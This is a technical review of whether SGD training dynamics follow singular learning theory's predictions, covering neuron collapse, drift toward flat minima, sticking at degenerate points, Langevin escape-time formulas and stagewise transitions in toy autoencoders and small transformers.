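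They also trained at a learning rate of 0.1 until training loss and test accuracy stopped improving, then continued for varying lengths of time before lowering the rate to 0.01. Longer training at the high rate left fewer independent neurons and gave higher test accuracy after the drop. They attribute this to the high rate moving weak features closer to an invariant set, so that those features take longer to escape after the drop. Longer training at the high rate also changes other properties of a network, so this correlation doesn't show that the collapse caused the improvement.

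The results for batch size fit the theory less well. Since $\eta/B$ sets the strength of the noise, smaller batches should have the same effect as higher learning rates. Chen, Kunin and colleagues instead found that changing the batch size shifted the number of independent neurons in complicated ways.

Besides attraction by noise, redundant neurons can result from weight decay or from similar neurons being slow to separate. Ziyin proves that sufficiently strong weight decay makes the symmetric solutions optimal even without noise, and Ramachandran and Sra observed weight decay driving neurons together under AdamW. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) bounds how long SGD takes to separate near-copies in terms of how often it samples an input that distinguishes them. If such inputs are rare, near-copies can persist without any force holding them together.

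Noise still seems important to the explanation. In Ziyin's experiments with matrix factorization, SGD with a large learning rate or strong gradient noise found low-rank solutions without weight decay, and removing the symmetry eliminated the low-rank structure. Ziyin and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with labels randomly corrupted at each step. When the corruption was strong, the network generalized best at settings close to the boundary where collapse began.

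### Drift along a valley of minima

When the optimal parameters form a smooth valley, noise can move SGD along it even though the average gradient on the valley floor is zero. The noise makes the parameters bounce back and forth across the valley. If the curvature in that direction is $h$ and the bouncing has variance $v$, the average excess loss is $\frac{1}{2}hv$. This creates a push of $-\frac{1}{2}v\nabla h$ along the valley, toward its flatter parts.

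When the valley has several curved directions, which way SGD is pushed along it depends on the noise. If $C = s^2H$, the variance is the same in every curved direction, as in the earlier quadratic example, so SGD moves toward a smaller sum of curvatures. If the noise is isotropic, the variance is proportional to $1/h$, so SGD moves toward a smaller sum of their logarithms. The posterior also favors a smaller sum of logarithms, because the free energy contains the term $\frac{1}{2}\sum\log h_i$. Suppose two curvatures are 10 and 0.1 at one place in the valley, and 4 and 4 at another. The sum of curvatures is lower at the second place (8 against 10.1), but the posterior density is four times higher at the first.

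Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, analyzed SGD that adds fresh random noise to the labels at every step. They assume squared-error loss and a model with bounded derivatives up to third order. They prove that a solution with zero training error attracts SGD if and only if it is a local minimum, among such solutions, of

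$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_w f(x_i,w)\|^2.$$

This is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, up to a constant factor. Without label noise, training stops near the first solution it reaches. In one experiment, they tried to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error went to zero with and without label noise, but test error went to zero only with label noise. They suggest that ordinary SGD might behave similarly on data that is hard to fit, since adding label noise is equivalent to training on two copies of each example with conflicting labels.

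Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, extended the analysis to any noise covariance and to much larger movements along the valley. The drift takes on the order of $\eta^{-2}$ steps, which is 10,000 steps at $\eta = 0.01$ and a million at $\eta = 0.001$. Their theorem holds in the limit of small learning rates and assumes the minima form a smooth surface on which the Hessian has constant rank $M$. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is then $M/2$ everywhere on the surface, so the theorem cannot show whether SGD tends toward smaller $\lambda$.

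On the curve $ab=1$ from the previous section, for example, the drift takes SGD from $(10, 0.1)$ toward $(1,1)$. Sharpness falls from 200 to 4 while $\lambda$ stays at $1/2$. Li and colleagues' main application is a linear model whose coefficients each have the form $u^2 - v^2$. If only $\kappa$ of $d$ features matter, SGD with label noise recovers the true coefficients from on the order of $\kappa\log d$ examples, whereas gradient descent from very large initial weights needs on the order of $d$. The drift ends at this sparse solution, on the edge of the valley, where the Hessian's rank has fallen from the number of examples $n$ to $\kappa$. But for typical data, higher-order terms in the training loss offset the drop in rank, so $\lambda$ is still $n/2$, the same as in the rest of the valley.

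Schmid and Murray derive a similar push without assuming label noise or zero training error. In their approximation, the mean of the parameters over many SGD runs descends the loss plus $\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma H)$, where $\Sigma$ is the parameters' covariance across runs. The added term pushes the mean away from regions of large positive curvature.

### Sticking on degenerate lines

In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer and Mace (2024) test whether SGD behaves as singular learning theory predicts on losses with one or two parameters. Their models predict $Q(w)x$, where $Q$ is a polynomial, and the targets are pure noise with variance 1. The excess loss is proportional to $Q(w)^2$. Because the targets are noisy, gradient noise can persist where the excess loss is zero, but only along $\nabla Q$.

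Two of the losses have a whole line of minima at $w_1 = 0$, with a special point at the origin:

| Loss | $\lambda$ on the line | $\lambda$ at the origin | Posterior within 0.1 of the origin, $n = 10^6$ | Same, $n = 10^{12}$ | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2w_1^2$ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 46% | 95% | Moves toward the origin |
| $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2w_1^4$ | 1/4 | 1/4 (multiplicity 2) | 11% | 47% | Stays on the line |

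The coefficients follow the standard definition. Corlouer and Mace use a formula that gives values twice as large. The posterior percentages are for a uniform prior on the disc of radius 1 and do not account for sampling noise.

For the first loss, noise keeps pushing SGD across the line, and the curvature across it is proportional to $w_2^4$. SGD therefore drifts toward the origin, where the curvature is lowest, but very slowly, because both the noise and the change in curvature shrink as it approaches. Corlouer and Mace ran 1,000 trajectories for 5,000 steps, and the distribution had still not reached the origin. At their learning rate of 0.01 and batch size of 20, the drift formula predicts that plain SGD takes about 300,000 steps to go from a distance of 1 from the origin to 0.5. It predicts that each further halving takes four times as long as the one before.

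For the second loss, $\nabla Q$ is zero everywhere on the line, so the gradient is zero for every example. Some of the trajectories apparently began on the line, where they could not have moved. Those that began away from it approached the line and then stayed at a nearly constant distance from the origin. Changing the sign of $w_1$ leaves this loss unchanged, so the line is an invariant set. The average curvature across it is zero, so by the earlier formula even weak noise draws SGD toward it. Movement along the line is proportional to $w_1^2$, so it fades even faster than $w_1$ does.

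Corlouer and Mace point out that SGD and the posterior differ on the second loss, since the posterior eventually concentrates at the origin. But $\lambda$ is the same at the origin as on the line, so the posterior concentrates at the origin only because of the multiplicity, and does so slowly. The contrast with SGD would be stronger for a loss in which a fully degenerate line led to a point with a smaller $\lambda$.

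They also tested losses with two separate minima. For $(w-w_0)^6(w+w_0)^4$, the coefficient is $1/6$ at $w_0$ and $1/4$ at $-w_0$. The posterior odds in favor of $w_0$ grow with the number of examples $n$ as $n^{1/12}$, which is only about three at a million examples, up to a constant factor. No trajectory that settled near $-w_0$ escaped during the experiment. The gradient is zero for every example at both minima, so gradient noise is almost zero near either one.

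For $(w-w_0)^4(w+w_0)^2$, by contrast, nearly all of 10,000 trajectories left the ordinary minimum at $-w_0$ for the degenerate one within 500 steps. The posterior also prefers the degenerate minimum, whose coefficient is $1/4$ rather than $1/2$, but the likely cause of the escapes is the sharpness of the minimum at $-w_0$. At their $w_0 = 1.8$, the learning rate times the curvature there is about 1.7, close to the instability threshold of 2, so a batch with slightly larger inputs than usual is enough to make the steps overshoot. Corlouer and Mace found that trajectories escaped faster when they moved the minima further apart, which makes $-w_0$ sharper but changes neither coefficient. Batch size had much less effect.

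### Where the effects agree with the posterior

Sticking can keep SGD from matching the posterior, because it can hold SGD at a degenerate point when the posterior favors a more degenerate one at the same loss. Isotropic noise would not fade at degenerate points as gradient noise does. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, finds that isotropic noise strongly biases the dynamics toward more singular minima, but the method doesn't immediately extend to noise whose covariance equals the Hessian.

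Drift toward flatter minima often agrees with the posterior, as in the first two-parameter loss. But the agreement depends on the sum of the curvatures falling as SGD approaches the more degenerate point, which need not happen. One counterexample is the three-parameter loss $\frac{1}{2}\bigl(s^4x^2 + (4-s)y^2\bigr)$, with $s$ between $-1$ and $1$. Its minima lie along $x=y=0$, where $\lambda$ is $3/4$ at $s=0$ and 1 elsewhere, so the posterior concentrates around $s=0$ as data accumulates. But the sum of the curvatures along this line is $s^4 + 4 - s$, which is smallest at $s \approx 0.63$, so SGD with label noise would drift away from the most degenerate point and settle near that value.

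Collapse resembles Bayesian model selection because both remove structure that the data supports only weakly. In a linear network, Chen, Kunin and colleagues show that SGD with learning rate $\eta$ and noise amplitude $\zeta$ never learns a component of the data whose strength is below $\eta\zeta^2/2$. This can improve generalization when the weak components are mostly noise. A posterior also leaves out weak components when the dataset is small. Omitting a component of strength $q$ lowers the log-likelihood by an amount proportional to $nq^2$ and reduces the complexity penalty by a multiple of $\log n$, so the posterior's threshold falls roughly as $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. SGD's threshold doesn't fall as the dataset grows, so with enough data, SGD at a fixed learning rate would still discard components that the posterior includes.

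None of the network experiments on collapse or drift estimated $\lambda$. They counted neurons, measured rank or sparsity, or compared test error. A network with many redundant neurons is probably more degenerate than one without them, but these experiments don't show how much of the difference $\lambda$ would capture, or whether the two networks had the same loss.

Noise may also matter less in ordinary training than these examples suggest. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that SGD learned the components of the data in the same order as noiseless gradient descent, from strongest to weakest, but more slowly. The collapse formula predicts this slowing at learning rates below the threshold, where noise reduces the rate of escape without reversing it. Without label noise, the distribution they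 derive for the end of training matches the noiseless solution. They also cite Vyas and colleagues, who switched convolutional networks and transformers from high to low noise partway through training. These networks converged to the same solution as with low noise throughout.

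## Can the learning coefficient predict where noisy training goes and how long it stays?

For Langevin dynamics, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ and the multiplicity $m$ predict which way the parameters drift among equally good solutions and affect how long the parameters stay near one solution before crossing to another. Two mathematical papers from 2026 derive these results, one partly by heuristic argument. Both assume isotropic noise of constant strength, which SGD doesn't have. A third paper applies $\lambda$ to SGD, but its experiments hardly test the connection between the two.

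### Motion along the minima

Larsson writes Langevin dynamics as

$$dX = -\beta\nabla V(X)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB,$$

where $V$ is an analytic loss with minimum value zero, $B$ is Brownian motion and $\beta$ is large. The strong gradient term keeps the process in a thin layer around the zero set, where $V=0$, but noise still moves it along that set. One unit of time corresponds to about $1/\eta^2$ steps of an optimizer with learning rate $\eta = 1/\beta$.

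Take $V = x_1^{2k_1}x_2^{2k_2}$, whose zero set consists of the two axes, and start on the $x_1$-axis away from the origin. The loss pulls $x_2$ back toward zero so strongly that $x_2$ settles into a local equilibrium before $x_1$ has changed much. In that equilibrium the average of $\beta V$ is $1/(2k_2)$, which is also the value of $\lambda$ on this axis. (The LLC estimator relies on the same fact.) The drift of $x_1$ is $-2k_1\beta V/x_1$, and replacing $\beta V$ with its average gives

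$$dX_1 \approx -\frac{k_1}{k_2}\,\frac{1}{X_1}\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB_1.$$

This is the equation of a Bessel process of dimension $\delta = 1 - k_1/k_2$. When $\delta$ is a positive whole number, a Bessel process is the distance from the origin of a Brownian particle in $\delta$-dimensional space. The equation also makes sense for other values of $\delta$, and lower values mean a stronger pull toward zero. If $\delta$ is zero or negative, the process reaches zero and never leaves.

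For $V = x_1^4x_2^2$, the coefficient is $1/2$ on the $x_1$-axis and $1/4$ on the $x_2$-axis. A process that starts on the $x_1$-axis has dimension $-1$, so it hits the origin and can't return to that axis. It continues along the $x_2$-axis with dimension $1/2$ and can pass through the origin repeatedly without leaving that axis. If $k_1 = k_2$, as in the small network's loss $a^2b^2$, the dimension is 0 on both axes. The process then stops at the origin, where the multiplicity is 2 and the posterior also concentrates.

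The dimension depends only on the exponents, so rescaling a coordinate doesn't change it. But rescaling can change where noiseless gradient descent ends up. In the earlier example with loss $a^2b^4$, replacing $b$ with $c = 2b$ sent a run to the other axis. Langevin dynamics would end up on the axis with the smaller $\lambda$ in either case.

Larsson's theorem covers any analytic loss. It divides the zero set into strata, each containing the points with one particular pair of values $(\lambda, m)$. A stratum is deeper if its $\lambda$ is smaller, or if $\lambda$ is equal and $m$ is larger. The theorem concerns the integral

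$$\mathcal{E}_\beta(f,g) = \int \nabla f\cdot\nabla g\; e^{-\beta V(x)}\,dx,$$

which encodes how the process moves and is called its Dirichlet form. The functions $f$ and $g$ must be zero near all deeper strata, and their gradients must point along the stratum under study. Larsson proves that $\beta^\lambda(\log\beta)^{1-m}\,\mathcal{E}_\beta$ then converges to a similar integral over that stratum alone. The limiting integral defines a random motion on the stratum. Within the region considered, this motion can leave the stratum only by reaching a deeper one.

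This result answers an objection to singular learning theory, at least for Langevin noise. A critic in *My impression of singular learning theory* accepted that volume clusters at singular points but saw no mechanism attracting SGD to them. In Larsson's limit, the mechanism is a drift that grows without bound as the process approaches a deeper stratum.

### Where SGD behaves differently

Where training goes depends strongly on the noise, as two losses in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* show. Both have a line of minima at $w_1 = 0$. Near this line, the loss $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2w_1^2$ is approximately $w_2^4w_1^2$, so Langevin motion along the line has a Bessel dimension of $-1$. For the loss $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2w_1^4$, the dimension is 0. Langevin dynamics should therefore reach the origin and stay there on both losses, but SGD moves slowly toward the origin on the first and sticks to the line on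 the second.

Even on the first loss, a Bessel process speeds up as it nears the origin, while SGD slows down. The Bessel process takes time proportional to the square of the distance, so each halving of the distance takes a quarter as long as the one before. For SGD, each halving takes about four times as long as the one before. This follows from the difference in drift described in the previous section, since the logarithm of the curvature goes to minus infinity at the origin while the curvature itself levels off at zero.

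SGD and Langevin dynamics can also drift in opposite directions. For the previous section's loss, $\frac{1}{2}(s^4x^2+(4-s)y^2)$, label noise drives SGD away from the most degenerate point, $s=0$. The same averaging argument gives Langevin dynamics a drift of $-2/s + 1/(2(4-s))$, which points back toward $s=0$.

### From the limit to a training run

Larsson's proof shows that the integrals converge, but not that the paths of the process come to resemble those of the limiting motion (weak convergence). It also doesn't join the motions on separate strata into one process. So even for Langevin dynamics, the descent from shallower to deeper strata is still a conjecture, though a well-supported one.

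At any finite $\beta$, the process can leave a deep stratum after entering it, because its long-run distribution is still the Gibbs distribution, which concentrates only slowly around the little network's crossing.

A harder problem is that the theorem is about the loss on a fixed training set, while singular learning theory derives its coefficients from the average loss on unlimited data. Suppose the little network has a million training examples whose targets are pure noise. The best fit is then typically $ab = c$, with $c$ around 0.001 in magnitude, because the network can fit a little of the noise. The minima form a smooth curve with $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$ everywhere, so there is no crossing or deeper stratum, and the theorem as stated would predict no absorption. Isotropic noise would still pull the process toward the bend in the curve, about 0.04 from the origin, so the theory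 may be roughly right on larger scales. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a similar concern about the free-energy formula, which holds exactly only if the singularity is exact in the limit of infinite data. Larsson lists the relation between the two losses as an open problem.

Larsson's theorem still holds with weight decay, which adds a pull toward smaller weights along each stratum, but networks with non-analytic activations, such as ReLU, would need a separate theory.

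### How long a run stays in a well

Larsson's process moves only through connected minima. If the most degenerate solution belongs to a separate piece of the zero set, the process must climb over a barrier to reach it. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculate how long that takes on average. They consider Langevin dynamics at temperature $\varepsilon$,

$$dX = -\nabla L(X)\,dt + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,dB,$$

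where the minima form two separate connected sets, or wells, $A$ and $B$, both with zero loss. Let $h$ be the height of the lowest pass between them and $d$ the number of parameters. For a run that starts in $A$, the mean time $\tau$ to reach a small neighborhood of $B$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \sim C_A\;\varepsilon^{\lambda_A - d/2}\,\bigl(\log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)^{m_A-1}\,e^{h/\varepsilon} \qquad (\varepsilon\to 0).$$

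The formula comes from taking a large number of runs in $A$ and dividing that number by the rate at which runs leave over the pass. The number in the well is proportional to its Gibbs weight, which the volume law implies scales as $\varepsilon^{\lambda_A}(\log(1/\varepsilon))^{m_A-1}$. The flow over the pass scales as $\varepsilon^{d/2}e^{-h/\varepsilon}$, since few runs climb that high and a colder process has a narrower passage. For an ordinary minimum, $\lambda_A = d/2$, so the powers of $\varepsilon$ cancel and the formula reduces to the classical Eyring–Kramers law for chemical reaction rates.

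At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, lowering $\lambda_A$ from 2 to 1 makes the mean stay 100 times as long if the constants are equal. Raising the barrier by only 0.046 would have the same effect. The theorem of Azizian and colleagues is too coarse to show a factor of this size.

Exchanging the wells gives the mean time for the return trip. The flow over the pass is the same in both directions and cancels, which leaves

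$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\tau_{A\to B}]}{\mathbb{E}[\tau_{B\to A}]} \approx C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda_A-\lambda_B}$$

when the multiplicities are equal. With $n$ in place of $1/\varepsilon$, this is the posterior odds ratio from the first section. But $\lambda_A$ affects only how long runs stay in $A$. The time a run needs to get from $B$ to $A$ depends on $\lambda_B$ and the pass, so a degenerate well is no easier to find from the other side of a barrier.

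Wang and Zhu work through an example with two parameters. One well is a circle of minima along which the curvature across the circle drops to zero at a single point, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. Putting numbers into their formula gives a barrier of about 0.74 and a mean escape time of about

$$1.5\;\varepsilon^{-1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon)\,e^{0.74/\varepsilon}.$$

Lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the length of the stay by about 3,100. The terms from $\lambda$ and $m$ account for a factor of 1.8, and the exponential accounts for the rest.

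### Conditions on the escape formula

The formula requires an analytic loss on a torus, a space in which every parameter is periodic like an angle. Wang and Zhu point out that some quantum neural networks have periodic parameters. Ordinary weights aren't periodic, so a proof for them would have to show that they don't diverge to infinity during training, which seems a manageable technical problem.

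The condition on the pass is more restrictive. All the lowest routes between the wells must go through one ordinary saddle, where the loss curves downward in one direction and upward in all the others. The little network meets this condition when it learns the function $x$. Its minima $ab = 1$ form two branches, and the lowest route between them goes through the origin, which is an ordinary saddle. In a larger network, some units usually remain active at a saddle. If the network has the rescaling symmetry described earlier, an active unit gives the saddle a direction with zero curvature, so the theorem doesn't apply. Wang and Zhu leave degenerate saddles and multiple passes to future work.

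Separate wells may also compute the same function. For example, both branches of $ab=1$ do, so crossing from one to the other would not change the network's behavior.

The formula gives the mean escape time in the limit of low temperature, which isn't enough to tell whether a given training run will escape. *From Quantum Tunneling to Classical Optimization through Instantons* (2026) treats escape times as exponentially distributed. The median is then 69 percent of the mean, and a run one-tenth as long as the mean has about a 10 percent chance of escaping. Low temperature also makes escapes extremely rare. With $h = 0.3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the exponential factor is about $10^{13}$. At such temperatures, a hundredfold difference between two wells would rarely matter in practice, because runs wouldn't leave either one.

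### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

*Almost Bayesian*, by Max Hennick and Stijn De Baerdemacker, tries to include $\lambda$ in a theory of SGD itself. It starts with the distance between the weights and their initial position. In Brownian motion this distance grows as the square root of time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker found that the weights of small networks moved faster than this early in training (superdiffusion) and slower later (subdiffusion). Earlier researchers had seen the same pattern, and some had found that the distance grew only as the logarithm of time. Physicists call such departures from Brownian motion anomalous diffusion.

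The theory compares the loss surface to porous rock, in which dead ends and narrow channels slow a diffusing particle. Suppose the distance travelled grows as $t^{1/d_w}$ and the volume visited as $t^{d_s/2}$. Physicists call $d_w$ the walk dimension and $d_s$ the spectral dimension. In many porous media $d_w = 2d_f/d_s$, where $d_f$ is the fractal dimension of the pore space. Hennick and De Baerdemacker put $\lambda$ in place of $d_f$, and obtain a diffusion coefficient

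$$D_\xi = \xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s},$$

where $\xi$ is the length scale over which they average. If $D_\xi$ is roughly constant in some region and SGD reaches a steady state there, the density of runs is proportional to $e^{-\gamma L/D_\xi}$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the gradient term. This is a tempered posterior with a flat prior. The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, adds that the steady state may not exist.

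Two steps in this derivation are doubtful. The fractal dimension $d_f$ increases with the amount of space available to the particle, whereas $\lambda$ decreases. If a network has 1,000 parameters and only 10 directions affect the loss, $\lambda$ is 5 and the set of minima has 990 dimensions. With isotropic noise, the particle could diffuse freely through all 990, which would make $d_s$ equal to 990 by the paper's definition. But according to one of the paper's lemmas, $d_s$ can't exceed $\lambda$, which is 5 here.

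The other doubtful step replaces SGD's anisotropic noise with isotropic noise. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, and show that its distance from a multiple of the identity goes to zero as the learning rate shrinks or the batch size grows. The distance goes to zero only because the noise itself does. If the noise is 1,000 times stronger in one direction than in another, it remains 1,000 times stronger at any learning rate, and that imbalance makes SGD's distribution differ from a posterior.

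### What the displacement measurements test

Hennick and De Baerdemacker measured displacement in several pretrained networks during further training:

| Network | What they trained with SGD | $\lambda$ | $d_s$ | $r^2$ of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | Whole language model, 1,000 steps | 32 | 21.4 | 0.98 |
| TinyLlama-15M | Same | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.98 |
| TinyStories-33M | Same | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.98 |
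| ResNet18 | New output layer of an image classifier, 2,000 steps | 72.05 | 0.57 | About 1 |
| ResNet34 | Same | 73.5 | 0.62 | About 1 |
| VGG16 | Same | 159.7 | 0.14 | About 1 |

The fits look impressive, but they don't test the role of $\lambda$. To find $d_s$, Hennick and De Baerdemacker fit the line

$$\log R(t) = \frac{d_s}{2\lambda}\log t + c$$

to the measured displacement $R(t)$ and solve for $d_s$. The data determine only the slope. If the estimate of $\lambda$ were ten times larger, $d_s$ would also be ten times larger and the fit would be exactly as good. A high $r^2$ therefore shows only that displacement followed a power law. The predicted bound $d_s \le \lambda$ is equivalent to a slope of at most $1/2$, so confirming it shows only that the motion wasn't superdiffusive. With the optimizer Adam, TinyStories-1M broke the bound, with $d_s = 36.6$ and $\lambda = 32$. Hennick and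 De Baerdemacker acknowledge that the theory is less reliable for Adam.

The image classifiers are a particularly weak test. Their pretrained weights were frozen, and their new output layer was trained with Adam before the switch to SGD. For the two ResNets, the fitted slope is about 0.004, so total displacement grew by about 3 percent over 2,000 steps of SGD. Almost any smooth curve would fit such a small change. Training only the output layer is also a convex problem, and it lacks most of the degeneracy that the theory is meant to describe.

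Fifty networks with the same architecture, trained on MNIST from different random weights, give a better idea of how much $\lambda$ explains. Their estimated coefficients ranged from 18 to 24, but their spectral dimensions ranged from $-0.3$ to 15.5, so networks with nearly the same $\lambda$ moved in very different ways. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also report that, with large batches and low learning rates, total displacement correlates strongly with average $\lambda$ across MNIST runs. That finding doesn't depend on the regression, but it could have a simpler cause, such as both quantities rising as a network learns more.

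Subdiffusion doesn't require degenerate minima either. In the quadratic example from an earlier section, SGD's variance levels off at the same value in every curved direction, after about $1/(\eta h)$ steps for curvature $h$. Suppose each tenfold range of curvature, such as 0.01 to 0.1, contains the same number of directions. Each tenfold increase in training time then adds the same amount to the squared displacement, which therefore grows as the logarithm of time. This is much slower than Brownian motion.

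### Matching a posterior on the moons dataset

Hennick and De Baerdemacker also compared SGD with a posterior directly. They trained 500 networks with two hidden layers of 64 units on 512 points from two interlocking crescents, a standard toy dataset called "moons". They approximated the posterior with SGLD, clustered the solutions, and compared the share in each cluster. One cluster had a larger share under SGD than under the posterior. After they corrected for this with the tempering formula at $\xi = 0.5$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions was only 0.009.

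However, they had chosen $\xi$ by checking how well the theoretical distribution matched the SGD runs at different values. The close match shows that some amount of tempering makes the theoretical cluster shares agree with those from SGD, but not that the theory predicts the right amount. They had also started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest estimated $\lambda$, so the sampler could easily miss regions of high posterior probability that SGD never reached.

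Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret their formula as implying faster diffusion where $\lambda$ is small, but this is true only if $\xi$ is greater than 1. With $d_s = 10$ and $\xi = 2$, lowering $\lambda$ from 20 to 15 raises $D_\xi$ from 0.25 to 0.5. With $\xi = 0.5$, the value they used, the same change lowers $D_\xi$ from 4 to 2.

### What real gradient noise would require

Larsson's theorem and the escape formula both rely on the Gibbs distribution, which gives the process an explicit equilibrium with no circulating currents. SGD's noise generally prevents such an equilibrium, so neither result extends to SGD directly. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2026), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, find that the form of the limiting motion along the minima depends on the structure of the noise. An escape formula for SGD would also need a continuous approximation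 that stays accurate for the exponentially long time between crossings, which existing error bounds don't guarantee. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025), in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*, write that almost nothing is known about the relevant Fokker–Planck equations when the loss is non-convex.

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ can still have an effect when the noise varies with the loss. Suppose, for example, that the noise is isotropic with variance $2\varepsilon(L+\kappa)$, where the small constant $\kappa$ keeps some noise at the minima. Solving the Fokker–Planck equation gives a density proportional to $(L+\kappa)^{-1-1/\varepsilon}$. If $\lambda < 1+1/\varepsilon$, the volume law implies that the weight of a well scales as $\kappa^{\lambda-1-1/\varepsilon}$. If one well's $\lambda$ is lower than another's by $1/2$, a run therefore stays in it $\kappa^{-1/2}$ times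 as long, up to a constant factor. For $\kappa = 0.0001$, this ratio is 100. Here $\kappa$ takes the place of temperature in Wang and Zhu's formula.

The real gradient noise left at a minimum depends on the minimum and on the direction. Corlouer and colleagues found that in deep linear networks trained without label noise, the noise along each component of the data disappears once the network has learned that component. With label noise, the learned components follow Langevin dynamics, with noise whose strength is constant in each direction but differs between directions.

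## Do the stages of SGD training follow Bayesian phase transitions?

SGD training and Bayesian learning often pass through solutions in the same general order, from simple and inaccurate to complex and accurate. But the match is only approximate, and gradient descent produces the same pattern in models where a Bayesian phase transition can't be the cause.

### Two kinds of transition

A Bayesian phase transition is a jump of the kind described in the first section, in which the posterior moves from a simple but inaccurate solution $\alpha$ to a more accurate, more complex solution $\beta$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. If $c$ collects the smaller terms of the free-energy formula, including the prior's contribution, the preference reverses at the sample size where

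$$n\,(L_\alpha - L_\beta) = (\lambda_\beta - \lambda_\alpha)\log n + (c_\beta - c_\alpha).$$

Probability depends exponentially on free energy, so most of the posterior mass can move over a narrow range of $n$.

A dynamical transition happens within one training run. The loss plateaus while the parameters are near one critical point (where the gradient is zero), then drops as they move to another.

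Chen and colleagues conjecture that if training moves from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, then the posterior's preference also switches from $\alpha$ to $\beta$ at some sample size. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The converse need not hold. If the constants are ignored, the equation above has a solution for almost any transition that slightly lowers the loss and raises $\lambda$. So in practice the hypothesis mostly amounts to a claim that complexity rises when the loss falls. It doesn't predict when in training this happens.

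### Polygons in a toy autoencoder

Chen and colleagues studied the toy model of superposition, a tiny network that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to show how networks store more features than they have dimensions. The network squeezes six input features through two hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Each input has a single nonzero feature, with a random size between 0 and 1. The six columns of $W$ can be drawn as arrows in a plane, one per feature. Chen and colleagues proved that the loss has critical points, which they call $k$-gons, where $k$ of the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon and the others are zero. At the 5-gon, the network always outputs zero for the remaining feature, while at a variant called $5^+$ it outputs a small constant instead.

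| Critical point | $\lambda$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| $5^+$-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Moving from the 5-gon to the 6-gon fixes three more parameters (the two coordinates of an arrow and one bias), so $\lambda$ rises by $3/2$. Chen and colleagues calculated the constant terms from the prior density at each solution alone, which adds 2.75 to the free energy of the 6-gon. The two free energies are then equal when $0.02055\,n = 1.5\log n + 2.75$, at $n \approx 601$. When they sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each sample size, the 6-gon became more probable than the 5-gon between $n = 600$ and $n = 700$.

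This close agreement depends on a factor of two. The losses in the table are full squared errors, but the likelihood stated in the paper is $e^{-\|x-f\|^2/2}$, which halves the loss term in the free energy. Halving the loss gap moves the predicted crossover to about 1,317. If the sampler used the stated likelihood, the formula matches the observed crossover only if the constant is about $-3$ instead of $2.75$. It could be, since the calculation omits the curvatures at the two solutions. The sampling therefore confirms that the transition occurs near the predicted sample size, but it isn't a precise test of the formula.

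Chen and colleagues trained with SGD on 1,000 examples in batches of 20. They started some runs near a 4-gon and another 400 from samples of the posterior at $n=100$. Fewer than a third of the 30 random seeds in the first group produced a transition. The loss plateaued at the values of the known critical points, and the longest sequence went through variants of the 4-gon to the 5-gon and then to $5^+$. Each drop in loss came with a jump in the estimated LLC, a pattern they call opposing staircases. Some LLC estimates for the most degenerate 4-gons were negative, so only the order of the estimates is informative. Chen and colleagues concluded that all but two of the observed transitions probably have Bayesian antecedents. For those two, the answer depends on poorly known constants.

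No run went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the main transition in the posterior. The move to $5^+$ also fits the Bayesian theory poorly. Chen and colleagues' formula puts the crossover from the 5-gon to $5^+$ at about 1,600 examples, where the 6-gon already holds nearly all the posterior mass and the other two share about a hundred-millionth of it. The runs had only 1,000 examples. At that size, the same formula favors the 5-gon over $5^+$ by about 30 to 1, or by about 1,000 to 1 if the loss is halved. Unless the constants missing from the formula are large, SGD moved from the 5-gon to $5^+$ even though the posterior for its own training set favored the 5-gon.

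### Stages in transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues looked for similar stages in two larger networks. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters, and the other had about 50,000 and learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. They estimated the LLC throughout training, placed stage boundaries where the estimate leveled off, and then searched for changes in each network's behavior and structure.

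| Stage | Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Predicts from the frequencies of token pairs |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common longer phrases and uses word position |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads begin tracking the previous token |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Completes a circuit that continues repeated sequences |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Makes the best prediction that ignores the examples |
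| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression 3 and 4 | 40,000–320,000 | Becomes less reliable on unusually large inputs |

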